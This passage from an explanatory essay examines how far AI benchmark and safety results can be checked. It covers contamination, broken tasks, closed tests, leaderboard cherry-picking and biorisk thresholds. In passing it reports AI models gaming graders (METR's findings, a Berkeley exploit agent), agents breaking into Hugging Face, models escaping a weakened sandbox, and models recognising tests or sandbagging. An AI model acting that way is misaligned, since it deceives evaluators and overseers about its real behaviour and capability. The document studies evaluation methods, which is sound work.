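The GPT-5.2 example is the weakest, because a good programmer could have worked out the two-line fix from the hint. The wording of a programmer's comment is much harder to guess. Together, the examples are convincing evidence that all three models had seen some of the benchmark. But the post does not report how many of the 500 tasks each model could recall, so readers still cannot estimate c. OpenAI's conclusion that rising scores increasingly reflect exposure to the benchmark is plausible, but the published evidence does not show how large this effect is.

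OpenAI also competes on this benchmark, as The Decoder points out, and might gain from discrediting a test that makes its rivals look good. It chose which tasks to audit based on one of its own models' failures. But OpenAI had created the benchmark itself, reported contamination in its own model, and published examples that other people can check.

OpenAI's next audit also counts in the company's favour, because it found fault with SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks that OpenAI itself had recommended developers switch to. OpenAI retracted that recommendation on July 8, 2026, according to Notes from the Circus. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 tasks to be broken, and engineers who reviewed the same suspicious cases put the number at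 249.

Some of the broken tasks have tests that are too lenient, so an incomplete fix can pass. The best score had reached 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so the top model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. The engineers counted more broken tasks, which raises that minimum to 105. The model may have exploited lenient tests, guessed or remembered hidden requirements, or both. Such a benchmark can give too much credit on some tasks and too little on others, and the total score does not show which error is larger.

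### Full marks without solving anything

A grader that an agent can manipulate is a much bigger problem than lenient tests. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built an agent to exploit the scoring systems of eight well-known agent benchmarks. The agent solved none of the tasks, but it scored 100% or nearly 100% on six of the benchmarks, about 98% on another and 73% on the last. The researchers blame poor isolation, meaning that the benchmarks did not properly separate the agent from the system that graded its work.

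The Berkeley researchers designed their agent to cheat, so their results do not show that any published score is false. But ordinary models sometimes cheat without being told to. Buntz notes that in 2025 METR found OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet manipulating their graders. On certain tasks where the model could see how its work would be scored, it did this in every attempt.

How evaluators count cheating can greatly change a model's score. In June 2026, METR estimated the length of tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they would take a person. Notes from the Circus reports that the estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR excluded attempts that involved cheating, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. Counting cheating as failure is safest for someone who wants honest work, but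 it may understate the model's ability, since a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to solve it without cheating. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

### Correct answers marked wrong

Faulty grading can also make models look much worse than they are. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists reviewed questions from six physics benchmarks on which leading models had seemed to struggle. Of 308 apparent errors, they traced 194 to a defective question or official answer, 95 to the grader rejecting a correct answer, and only 19 to real mistakes by the model.

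Some grading errors were elementary. One question asked for the tension in a rope around three balls, each of weight P. GPT-5.6 Sol answered P/(3√6), and the official answer was (√6/18)P. The two are equal, but the grading program compared how they were written and gave the model no marks.

The corrected scores are much higher, though some of the increases are more convincing than others:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol's original score | Corrected score | Questions before and after |
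|---|---|---|---|
| CMT-Benchmark | 61.0% | 87.2% | 50, 49 |
| CritPt | 32.3% | 87.5% | 70, 54 |
| Physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam | 47.3% | 78.7% | 202, 116 |

The best evidence comes from CMT-Benchmark, which covers the theory of solids and liquids. Physicists reviewed all 50 questions, found 30 defective, repaired 29 and removed one. The grading method stayed the same, so the 26-point rise in score comes from correcting the questions and answers.

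The physicists worked out their own answers to 56 of CritPt's 70 questions because the official ones are secret. Before they repaired any questions, the model scored 82.6% on those 56. Even if it had failed the other 14, it would have scored about 66% on the full set, twice the published figure. This points to serious problems with the official grading or answer key, unless the physicists made many mistakes.

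The figure for Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test of expert knowledge, needs more caution. The model's score rose from 47.3% on 202 questions (about 96 correct) to 78.7% on 116 questions (about 91 correct) because the physicists removed 86 defective questions, not because the model got more answers right. All 86 came from the questions on which every attempt by the model in an earlier run had been marked wrong. Dropping defective questions makes sense, but nobody checked the ones the model had passed. If 20 of those were also defective, and the model had got them all right, removing them would lower the corrected score to about 74%.

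When the answer key is wrong, a capable model that works out the correct answer also loses the mark, while a model that has memorised the key gets it. Leakage and faulty grading can also cancel out. Take the earlier model with a true ability of 0.60, a quarter of the items memorised and a score of 0.70. If the grader also rejected two in nine of the correct answers that the model had worked out for itself, the score would be 0.25 + 0.45 × 7/9 = 0.60, which matches its true ability only by accident. A model with the same ability but no leaked items would get just 0.47 from the same grader.

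Using a language model as the grader helps with answers that are worded differently, but Hardt warns that such graders favour their own output. Researchers can correct for this bias by having people grade a sample of the answers. But Hardt says that when the model under test is at least as good as its grader, even the best correction helps no more than having people grade twice as many answers.

As models overtake the people who write the tests, disagreement with the answer key becomes weaker evidence that the model is wrong. Chandra and colleagues had leading physicists supply the problems and answers for TheoPhysEval, and at first thought several of GPT-6 Astra's correct answers were wrong. When they consulted the physicists again, they found subtle errors in the physicists' solutions, and Astra's answer matched the corrected solution each time. On a test of 50 problems, each correction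 raises the score by two percentage points.

Chandra and colleagues were right to correct the answer key, but researchers who recheck only the answers marked wrong will find only the errors that lowered the score. To find the errors that raised it, they would also have to recheck a random sample of the answers marked right.

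## What is gained and lost when AI tests are kept closed?

Nobody can find the errors in an answer key without seeing it, and the owners of some of the most closely watched AI tests show theirs to almost nobody. They do this mainly to prevent contamination. But "closed" covers several different arrangements. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) counts an evaluator as private if it hides any component of its evaluation, and hiding different components has different costs:

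| What is closed | Why someone might close it | What outsiders then cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| The test items and answers | To keep them out of training data | Check the questions or rerun the test |
| The model | To protect a product, or because it is unfinished or dangerous | Test the model, or confirm that it is the one on sale |
| The setup | To stop rivals from copying prompts and tools | Work out how much of the score comes from the setup |
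| The other results | To let developers try out unfinished models in private | Tell a typical result from the best of many |

A good reason for keeping one part of an AI test closed is seldom a good reason for closing another. Fear of contamination justifies hiding the questions, but not how many versions of a model a developer tried. Outsiders also know less about closed models. Costa's audit found estimates of the computing power used in training for all 35 models that anyone can download, but for only 8 of the 27 closed models. Without an estimate, outsiders can't tell whether a higher score came from a better method or more computing power.

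### FrontierMath, a secret test with one privileged reader

*FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) announced a benchmark of hundreds of original problems by expert mathematicians. A typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take days. The current version has 295 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 43 research-level problems in Tier 4. Only 12 of the 338 are public, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Epoch is much more open about the setup, as it is with its other tests, and it publishes logs for the public problems.

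When Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024, the public did not know that OpenAI had paid for it. Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI could read all the problems and most of the solutions, and Epoch could not share them with other companies without OpenAI's written permission. Epoch also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement, and received it only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model that December. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the arrangement.

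Epoch defended the arrangement in a reply to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. It said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train models on the problems, and that Epoch was keeping some solutions back as a check. As Epoch described it, the agreement covered only training, but a developer can also use a test to choose between versions of a model or to learn what kinds of problem to prepare for. In this respect, a test that only one competitor can read is worse for comparing companies than one that all of them or none of them can read.

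OpenAI's first FrontierMath score was also hard to interpret. In December 2024 its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that o3 could solve over 25% of the problems with a large computing budget, when other available models solved under 2%. In April 2025 Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released and got about 10%. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3*, concluded that the model had done worse than OpenAI stated. But BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* points out that the version that scored over 25% probably had more computing power than the released one, and that OpenAI's December results had included a lower score that matched Epoch's.

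A smaller model, o3-mini, had a similar gap. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* reports that it solved 32% of the problems in OpenAI's test, where it could run Python code, and 11% with Epoch's agent software. Neither gap is evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems. If anything, the released o3's low score suggests that it didn't, because a model that had memorised the solutions OpenAI held would probably have solved far more than 10%. But OpenAI advertised a score for o3 that customers could not get from the model it later sold them.

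The solutions that Epoch keeps back allow a more direct check for leaks. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compares a later OpenAI model's scores on the two kinds of problem:

| GPT-5.4 Pro's score | Problems whose solutions OpenAI holds | Problems whose solutions Epoch keeps back |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |

Epoch found neither difference statistically significant. In Tiers 1–3, the 10-point gap has a margin of error of about 15 points, so access to the solutions could have added as much as 25 points or nothing. In Tier 4, the model did much better on the problems OpenAI had not seen, which memorised solutions can't explain. The held-back problems in that tier may have been easier. Together, the results show no sign of a large leak, but 73 held-back problems are too few to rule out a moderate one.

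### Errors that outsiders could not see

In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark's problems, and that it believed most of the flags were right. Epoch released the revised benchmark in June, after correcting 135 problems and removing 12, together 42% of the original 350.

As with SWE-bench Verified, errors like these lower the highest score a model could honestly get. If a third of the official answers were unusable, the highest honest score was about 67%, and GPT-5.4 Pro's 50% on Tiers 1–3 was about three quarters of that. Readers at the time could not have known this. OpenAI was better able than its rivals to find the errors, because it could compare its model's "wrong" answers with most of the official solutions.

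Secrecy probably helped the errors survive for a year and a half, since few people could look for them. But the flawed tasks in SWE-bench Verified were public, and they also lasted well over a year before OpenAI's audit. Public access helps only if people are willing to check the tasks, and checking research-level mathematics is slow and expensive. The owner of a closed benchmark can get some of the benefit of publication by paying independent experts to review a random sample of the secret items and publish the error rate.

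By September 2026, the leading models could solve most of Tier 4. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the corrected version. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI) reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that Astra had solved the last problem no AI had solved before and Epoch had declared the tier saturated.

The solutions OpenAI has cannot explain that score. Tier 4 has 41 private problems, so 98% means Astra missed only one. Epoch was holding back 20 Tier 4 problems before the revision removed seven from the tier. Even if all seven came from the held-back group, 13 would remain, and Astra must have solved at least 12 of them. The held-back problems could not prevent the suspicion that OpenAI's access caused, but they did provide evidence against it.

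### Does secrecy keep a benchmark useful for longer?

A benchmark is *saturated* when the best models all score about the same, near the highest score any model has reached, so it can no longer distinguish them. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) looked at 60 text benchmarks and found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private ones, even though models can't memorise the private ones.

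They measured saturation by comparing the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the gap that chance could produce:

R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

saturation index = e^(−R²)

If the top five models have the same score, R is 0 and the index is 1. As the gap grows relative to chance, the index falls towards 0. On the 500 problems of MATH-500, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, which gives an index of 0.92. Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark highly saturated if its index is at least 0.7, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks were.

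The count of nearly half the benchmarks as saturated depends heavily on how the index handles test size. To stop very large tests from dominating the results, the index treats a test of n questions as if it had only √n, so MATH-500 counts as a test of about 22 questions. With the usual formula, the standard error for MATH-500 would fall from 3.4 points to 0.7, and its index would be about 0.14, which counts as low saturation. When Akhtar and colleagues checked the effect of this choice, the ranking of the benchmarks hardly changed (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of them stayed in the same one of five categories. The comparison between public and private benchmarks is therefore safer than the count.

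The comparison is still weak, because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If about half of all benchmarks are saturated, the saturated shares of private and public benchmarks would have to differ by about 50 percentage points before a simple test could reliably tell the difference from chance. Akhtar and colleagues say their result rejects the hypothesis that public benchmarks saturate faster, but it would be more accurate to say they found no support for it. They also compared benchmarks at a single point in time, so they did not measure how fast any became saturated.

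Saturation is a different problem from contamination. Suppose a leak adds 5 points to each of the top five models' scores. All five scores are now wrong, but the gap between the best and the fifth-best is unchanged, and the index barely moves. The index also rises when models master a test without a leak, as they did with Tier 4. LiveBench, which regularly replaces its questions to avoid leaks, had an index of 0.99 while its top models scored only about 79%.

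The study is thus a reason to doubt that secrecy keeps a test difficult. It provides almost no evidence on whether secrecy keeps scores trustworthy, which is the main reason for keeping items secret. Larger tests tended to be less saturated, and Akhtar and colleagues recommend more questions, regular updates and a plan for retiring a benchmark once it can no longer distinguish between the best models.

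### Publishing only the best result

Hidden results can distort a score even when the questions are fresh and the grading is fair. The best-known dispute over this is about Chatbot Arena, a ranking run by LMArena. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. A statistical method turns the votes into ratings and gives more credit for beating a strong opponent. On the usual scale, a model rated 15 points above another wins about 52% of the votes between them, and a model rated 100 points above wins about 64%.

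In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined several sets of Arena records covering about two million votes and found that some developers tested many unnamed versions of a model before launch. Meta tested 27 in the month before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025. LMArena published a score only for the version a developer chose to release. Developers could see all their private scores before choosing that version, although LMArena thought its publication rule prevented cherry-picking.

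This inflates the published rating even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose a developer tests ten of them, and chance moves each one's rating up or down independently, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The average of the ten ratings will be about right. But the largest of ten random draws from a bell curve lies, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the middle, so the best of the ten will look about 15 points better than it is:

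| Equally good versions tested | Average overstatement of the best one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points |
| 10 | 15 points |
| 27 | 20 points |
| 50 | 22 points |

Psychologists who run several analyses and report only the most favourable one benefit from luck in the same way.

Singh and colleagues tested the effect by submitting two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies got ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points either way, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 10, as in the example above. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that these margins overlap, so the difference was ordinary noise. It was, but a developer who can choose which copy to release will still choose the one rated 1069.

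LMArena has a stronger case about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues describe their simulation inconsistently, reporting a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. LMArena pointed out that these figures depend on how much the simulated versions differed, which the researchers chose. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. By the arithmetic in the table, that would mean a typical rating error of about 5 points instead of 10.

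LMArena also argued that the gain disappears as new votes come in. This is right if people keep voting. Suppose the winner was 15 points too high after its private test, and the published rating gives old and new votes equal weight. Then:

remaining overstatement = 15 × private votes / (private votes + new votes)

The rating is still 7.5 points too high after 3,000 private votes and 3,000 new ones, but only 1.5 points too high after 27,000 new votes. The overstatement is therefore largest at launch, when a new model gets the most attention. LMArena said it would label such ratings "provisional" until they had 2,000 new votes, but only if the developer had more than ten models in private testing at once.

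LMArena also argues that private testing helps developers find their best model, which benefits everyone. This is partly true. If the true quality of the ten versions varies with a standard deviation of 10 points, and chance adds an error of the same size, the winner's rating will be about 22 points above the average version's true quality. About half of that gap is real improvement and half is luck, so the developer has found a better model, but the model's score is exaggerated. LMArena could remove the exaggeration by rating the chosen version again using only votes cast after the choice, which would be a replication in the strict sense. Singh and colleagues instead propose publishing every private score and limiting each developer to about three private versions at a time.

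The two sides also disagree about fairness. Singh and colleagues found no privately tested models from academic laboratories and think that only some developers knew they could submit several. LMArena replied that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that anyone could submit as many as LMArena had room for. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since several of the researchers work at Cohere, a developer that competes on the leaderboard (as the paper discloses), and LMArena was defending its own product. The programmer Simon Willison complained that LMArena's first replies avoided the central point, that developers could test dozens of models and publish only the best score.

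Developers whose models appear more often also see more of the visitors' questions. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the Arena's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared about 30%. When they trained a model on a mixture that was 70% Arena data, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena rightly objected that ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and uses a language model as judge, so the gain might not carry over to human voters. Still, the experiment shows that fresh questions are only a partial defence, because a developer can prepare for the kind of question that visitors ask.

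### The Llama 4 that nobody could download

In April 2025 Meta announced an Arena rating of 1417 for Llama 4 Maverick and attributed the rating to "an experimental chat version". Meta had released a different version for download. LMArena then said that Meta should have made it clearer that the rated model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (both statements quoted in Willison 2025).

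The released version ranked below several older models when LMArena added it. A social media post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* put it in 32nd place. Luck among 27 private versions might add about 20 points, which probably can't explain a fall that large. The customisation is a better explanation. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's contests, including the questions, answers and votes. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the experimental version consistently wrote longer, more heavily formatted answers with many emoticons.

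The 1417 rating may have accurately measured how much visitors liked the experimental version, but it misled readers, who took it as a rating of the model they could download. Outsiders could discover the mistake only because Meta had released a version that LMArena could test, and because LMArena then published the votes.

### Questions with no answers to leak

One way to avoid the trade-off between secrecy and checking is to ask questions that nobody has answered. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a public benchmark of 68 unsolved problems from a collection named after the mathematician Paul Erdős. Since no solutions existed when Epoch launched it, no model could have memorised one. The AI has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, so the benchmark doesn't need an answer key that might contain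 errors.

In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) tested five AI systems with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%. Epoch AI (2026) reports that people or AI systems had solved 17 of them by late October 2026, and links to the proofs and the models' full working where these have been published.

The design works only where a computer can recognise a correct answer, which excludes, for example, most medical advice and most writing. It also becomes less reliable as solutions are published, because later models may have trained on them. In October, none of the models Epoch had tested had training data recent enough to include any of the solutions. Later models' training data will be recent enough, and Epoch will then have to drop the solved problems or find new ones.

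### Who can check an AI achievement?

Developers also announce achievements other than benchmark scores, and some require readers to trust the developer much more than others. A proof that a computer can check requires the least trust. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the time needed to solve a logic problem called 3-SAT grows exponentially with the problem's size. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) reports that the refutation came with a proof in Lean, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. A reader can run the checker without knowing which model found the proof, what prompt it used or how many attempts it needed.

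People still have to confirm that the statement in Lean means the same as the theorem in the headline, a point Zvi Mowshowitz raises about an earlier set of OpenAI results in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. Confirming this is much less work than checking a long proof, and any expert can do it because the statement is public.

Ten correct proofs are still correct no matter how many other problems the model failed to solve, but readers need to know about the failures to judge how often it succeeds. OpenAI's Noam Brown acknowledged that the company had tried other major problems without success, and the announcement did not list them. Adamczewski and Bloom's 3% figure is far less impressive than ten solved problems, but it is more useful for judging reliability because it includes the failures.

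A public proof may also come with claims that outsiders can't check. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core of the proof with no human input. Anyone can check the algorithm, but they would need Anthropic's records to check how the model found it.

Sometimes a developer has good reason to withhold the result itself. In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods, which could have helped attackers. After a briefing from the US government, Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and affected algorithms in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026).

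This confirmation is strong evidence, because the agency has the expertise to judge the claim and would embarrass itself by endorsing a false one, but it is weaker than a public proof. Readers have to trust the agency's judgement, and they don't know how much it saw or whether it repeated the work. They also know only what the agency chose to confirm, so they can't judge how serious the weaknesses are. The need for trust may be temporary, since the companies could publish their methods once people have switched to safer systems.

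Internal productivity figures require the most trust in the developer. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents' unaided completion rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. OpenAI's own staff assigned the tasks, and both the tasks and the standard for success were internal to the company.

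The figure could be reported honestly and still mislead. OpenAI reported success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves its models. If these were the only two kinds of task and 40% of the tasks were monitoring, the overall rate would be about 47%. If staff then learned what the agents were good at and raised the monitoring share to 60%, the overall rate would rise to about 57% without the agents improving at either kind of task. OpenAI's staff presumably do learn which tasks to hand over, so some of the rise since March may have come from better delegation.

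OpenAI published the unflattering 25% as well as the 79%, which is a modest reason to take the report seriously. It could give readers a better reason without revealing its research by letting an outside auditor pick a random sample of the tasks, judge whether the agents completed them, and publish the success rate for each kind of task.

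## Why are AI safety results harder to check than capability results?

A single success can establish a capability. A model that produces a correct proof has shown that it can, even if its next attempt fails. Safety results are often claims that a model will not do something, or will do it only very rarely, and no number of clean tests can prove that. Suppose evaluators run 1,800 tests and see no dangerous behaviour. By a common statistical rule of thumb, the true rate could still be as high as 3 / 1,800, or one in 600. A company that ran a million agents might face more than 1,600 incidents.

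Safety claims therefore need more testing than capability claims do, but outsiders can usually do less of it.

### Tests and models that outsiders can't get

Publishing a safety test can spread dangerous information, so developers have a reason to hide it that does not apply to maths tests. A question about how to make a biological weapon can reveal part of the method, and a correct answer reveals more. The owner of a maths benchmark can publish the questions after retiring the test, but a weapons test may never be safe to publish.

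When the tasks are secret, readers can't tell whether two scores measure the same thing. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3% on CyScenarioBench, a test of hacking ability, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber scored 61%. According to a footnote, the two labs' scores come from different tasks, so Mythos 5.2 may have scored higher because it is better at hacking or because its tasks were easier.

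Safeguards also make safety results harder to check. Anthropic offers the same underlying model in two forms: Fable 5.2, which anyone can use, and Mythos 5.2, which has looser safeguards and is open only to organisations that Anthropic has vetted. When Fable blocks a biology question, a different model, Opus 5, answers it, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). An outsider who ran a biology test on Fable would therefore get a mixture of two models' answers. The score would be a useful measure of how much help the public can get, but it would not show what the underlying model could do for someone who got past the safeguards.

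Outsiders have no access to many unreleased models. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the main model involved as an internal prototype that the company never intended to release, so no customer could have discovered beforehand what it would do.

Models also change or become unavailable. METR tested Mythos 5.2 before its release, but the version METR received was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Customers temporarily lost access to an earlier model, Mythos 5, because of US export controls. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the prototype and barred its own researchers from using it. This was a reasonable precaution, but now nobody can rerun the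 model to find out how often it would do the same thing.

### Models that recognise a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. A model that behaves better when it recognises a safety test will look safer than it is. Evaluation awareness usually matters less for capability tests, because a model that tries its best in both tests and ordinary use will get an accurate score. The exception is *sandbagging*, where a model deliberately does badly.

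Suppose a model misbehaves at a rate b when it suspects nothing, recognises a share r of the tests, and behaves perfectly in those. Then:

observed rate of misbehaviour = (1 − r) × b

If b is 10% and r is 80%, the tests will show a rate of only 2%. Another evaluator who reran them would probably also get about 2%, so the result would be reproducible but wrong, as with leaked questions.

Researchers can't measure a model's ability to recognize tests just by asking it. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) points out that asking whether a prompt is a test can make the model more likely to identify it as one. Researchers can instead use a *probe*, a simple program trained to tell from the model's internal activity whether a prompt came from a test or from ordinary use.

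*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes could tell test prompts from non-test prompts in all six models studied. Given one prompt of each kind, a probe would pick out the test more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That figure may be slightly too high because it comes from whichever layer of the model worked best.

This is one of the few safety findings that several teams have confirmed. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports eight experiments on 37 models from seven families and describes the work as an independent replication, which was possible because anyone can download the models. The paper treats it as a separate question whether recognising a test changes how safely a model behaves, and warns that safety claims can mislead if evaluators do not specify which kind of awareness they measured. A probe may also detect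 something superficial, such as the format of a multiple-choice question, that has no effect on the model's behaviour.

Some models say they suspect a test. In 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 told its evaluators that it thought they were testing it and that it would prefer them to be honest about it. It showed this kind of awareness in about 13% of one set of automated tests, according to G4Media's *„Cred că mă testați”*, a Romanian report of a *Guardian* story. Anthropic said that earlier models might have noticed that its scenarios were fictional and just played along. Counting stated suspicions therefore probably misses many cases.

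The problem seems to be growing. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

This makes one of Anthropic's most encouraging results harder to interpret. The company gave its models more than 1,800 tasks inside a *sandbox*, a closed environment that is meant to stop a model from affecting anything outside. Anthropic had deliberately weakened this one, and most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Help Net Security reports how often each model used passwords or files placed outside the sandbox:

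| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The drop from 21% to 3.1% could mean that Mythos 5.2 behaves better, or that it is better at recognising tests. For test recognition to explain the whole drop, the model would have to recognise at least 85% of the scenarios and behave perfectly in those (1 − 3.1/21 ≈ 0.85). If it recognised far fewer, much of the improvement is real. The most useful figure would be the escape rate in scenarios where the model showed no sign of suspicion, though it could still have been suspicious without showing it.

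### A verdict that rests on judgement

Several developers have set *thresholds*, levels of dangerous capability that require stricter safeguards. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons. It reaches CB-2 if it could give a well-resourced team the rare expertise needed for a novel weapon. In November 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2.

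Mowshowitz quotes some of the evidence, which comes from an exercise where participants used the model to work on two scenarios. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it, and in the other, 14 of 16 said so. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 days in the same kind of exercise with Opus 5.5. But none of the resulting reports scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how original its ideas were.

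Anthropic decided that these weaknesses outweighed the time saved. Mowshowitz agrees, but asks what result would have led to the opposite decision, and doubts that this method would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. An outsider could repeat the exercise, get the same numbers and still reach a different conclusion, because the published evidence doesn't include a threshold at which the decision would change.

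*Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the previous model, Mythos 5.1, also accepts Anthropic's conclusion but criticises how the company reached it. Some of the exercises may have involved fewer than ten experts, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. In one automated test, the human participants had an estimated two to ten times the model's resources, which could have made the model look weaker than it is. The reviewers mainly object that Anthropic had disclosed no outside assessment of the chemical and biological risks, though it had let outsiders assess other risks.

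Another of Anthropic's thresholds is whether AI has doubled the speed of the company's AI progress, and the verdict depended on whether Anthropic counted only the acceleration it had observed or also what it expected. Mowshowitz cites an estimate that progress was 1.88 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold. A day after the release, it said in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, because its policy covers acceleration that it either observes or expects, and it expected this from future models.

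Readers may not even be able to tell what a safety assessment concluded. Anthropic's published assessment of Mythos 5 described the risk from misaligned behaviour as "low" in the summary and "very low" in the body. Neither phrase had a number attached, so readers could not have worked out which was right. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary to "very low".

*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes that developers set warning levels in advance, below the main threshold. Partial evidence would then trigger extra precautions, and the developer would have to justify not taking them. With only a single high threshold, any missing evidence counts as a reason to say that the model has not crossed it. Setting the levels in advance resembles preregistration in psychology. A developer could still set them too high, but outsiders would know what they were.

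Safety judgements don't always favour the developer. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed work on its next model after finding that the model's hacking ability had reached a level the company calls critical. OpenAI did not say who made that decision, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. OpenAI disputes that headline, according to Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team*.

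### A safety test that others could repeat

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to work with either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. Over eight weeks, participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory, trying to complete tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence, without anyone teaching them how.

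The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 managed this (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). Experts and practised forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. AI models had outperformed experts on written biology tests, but in this trial they did not give beginners a clear advantage.

So few people succeeded that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds of success. Its null result is therefore weak evidence against a doubling, and it does not show that the models gave no help. People with AI also got further on average through the steps of every task. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had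 finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned one.

One result also depended on which participants were counted. Among all participants, 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded in growing cells, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among the 128 who attended regularly, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. The first comparison is less prone to bias because it keeps the groups as they were randomly assigned.

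Other researchers could repeat this trial because of its design. Hong and colleagues registered the main outcome before the work began and the analysis plan before they knew who was in which group. The staff who judged the samples also did not know who was in which group. Participants produced a virus that is not known to cause disease, so the team could publish its criteria for success without describing how to make a dangerous virus.

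Repeating the trial would still be difficult. The models ran without the usual safety filters, so another team would probably need the developers' help. Two new models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, also came out during the trial, and participants were free to use them. By now a new team would want to test much stronger models. If AI users then did far better, the original result could still be right, because the models would have changed. Psychologists rarely have this problem, because human memory changes little between one study and the next.

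Anthropic's decision and the trial answer different questions:

| | Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.2 | Trial by Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | A model about to be released | Models available in mid-2025 |
| Threat | A skilled team making a novel weapon | Beginners learning laboratory work |
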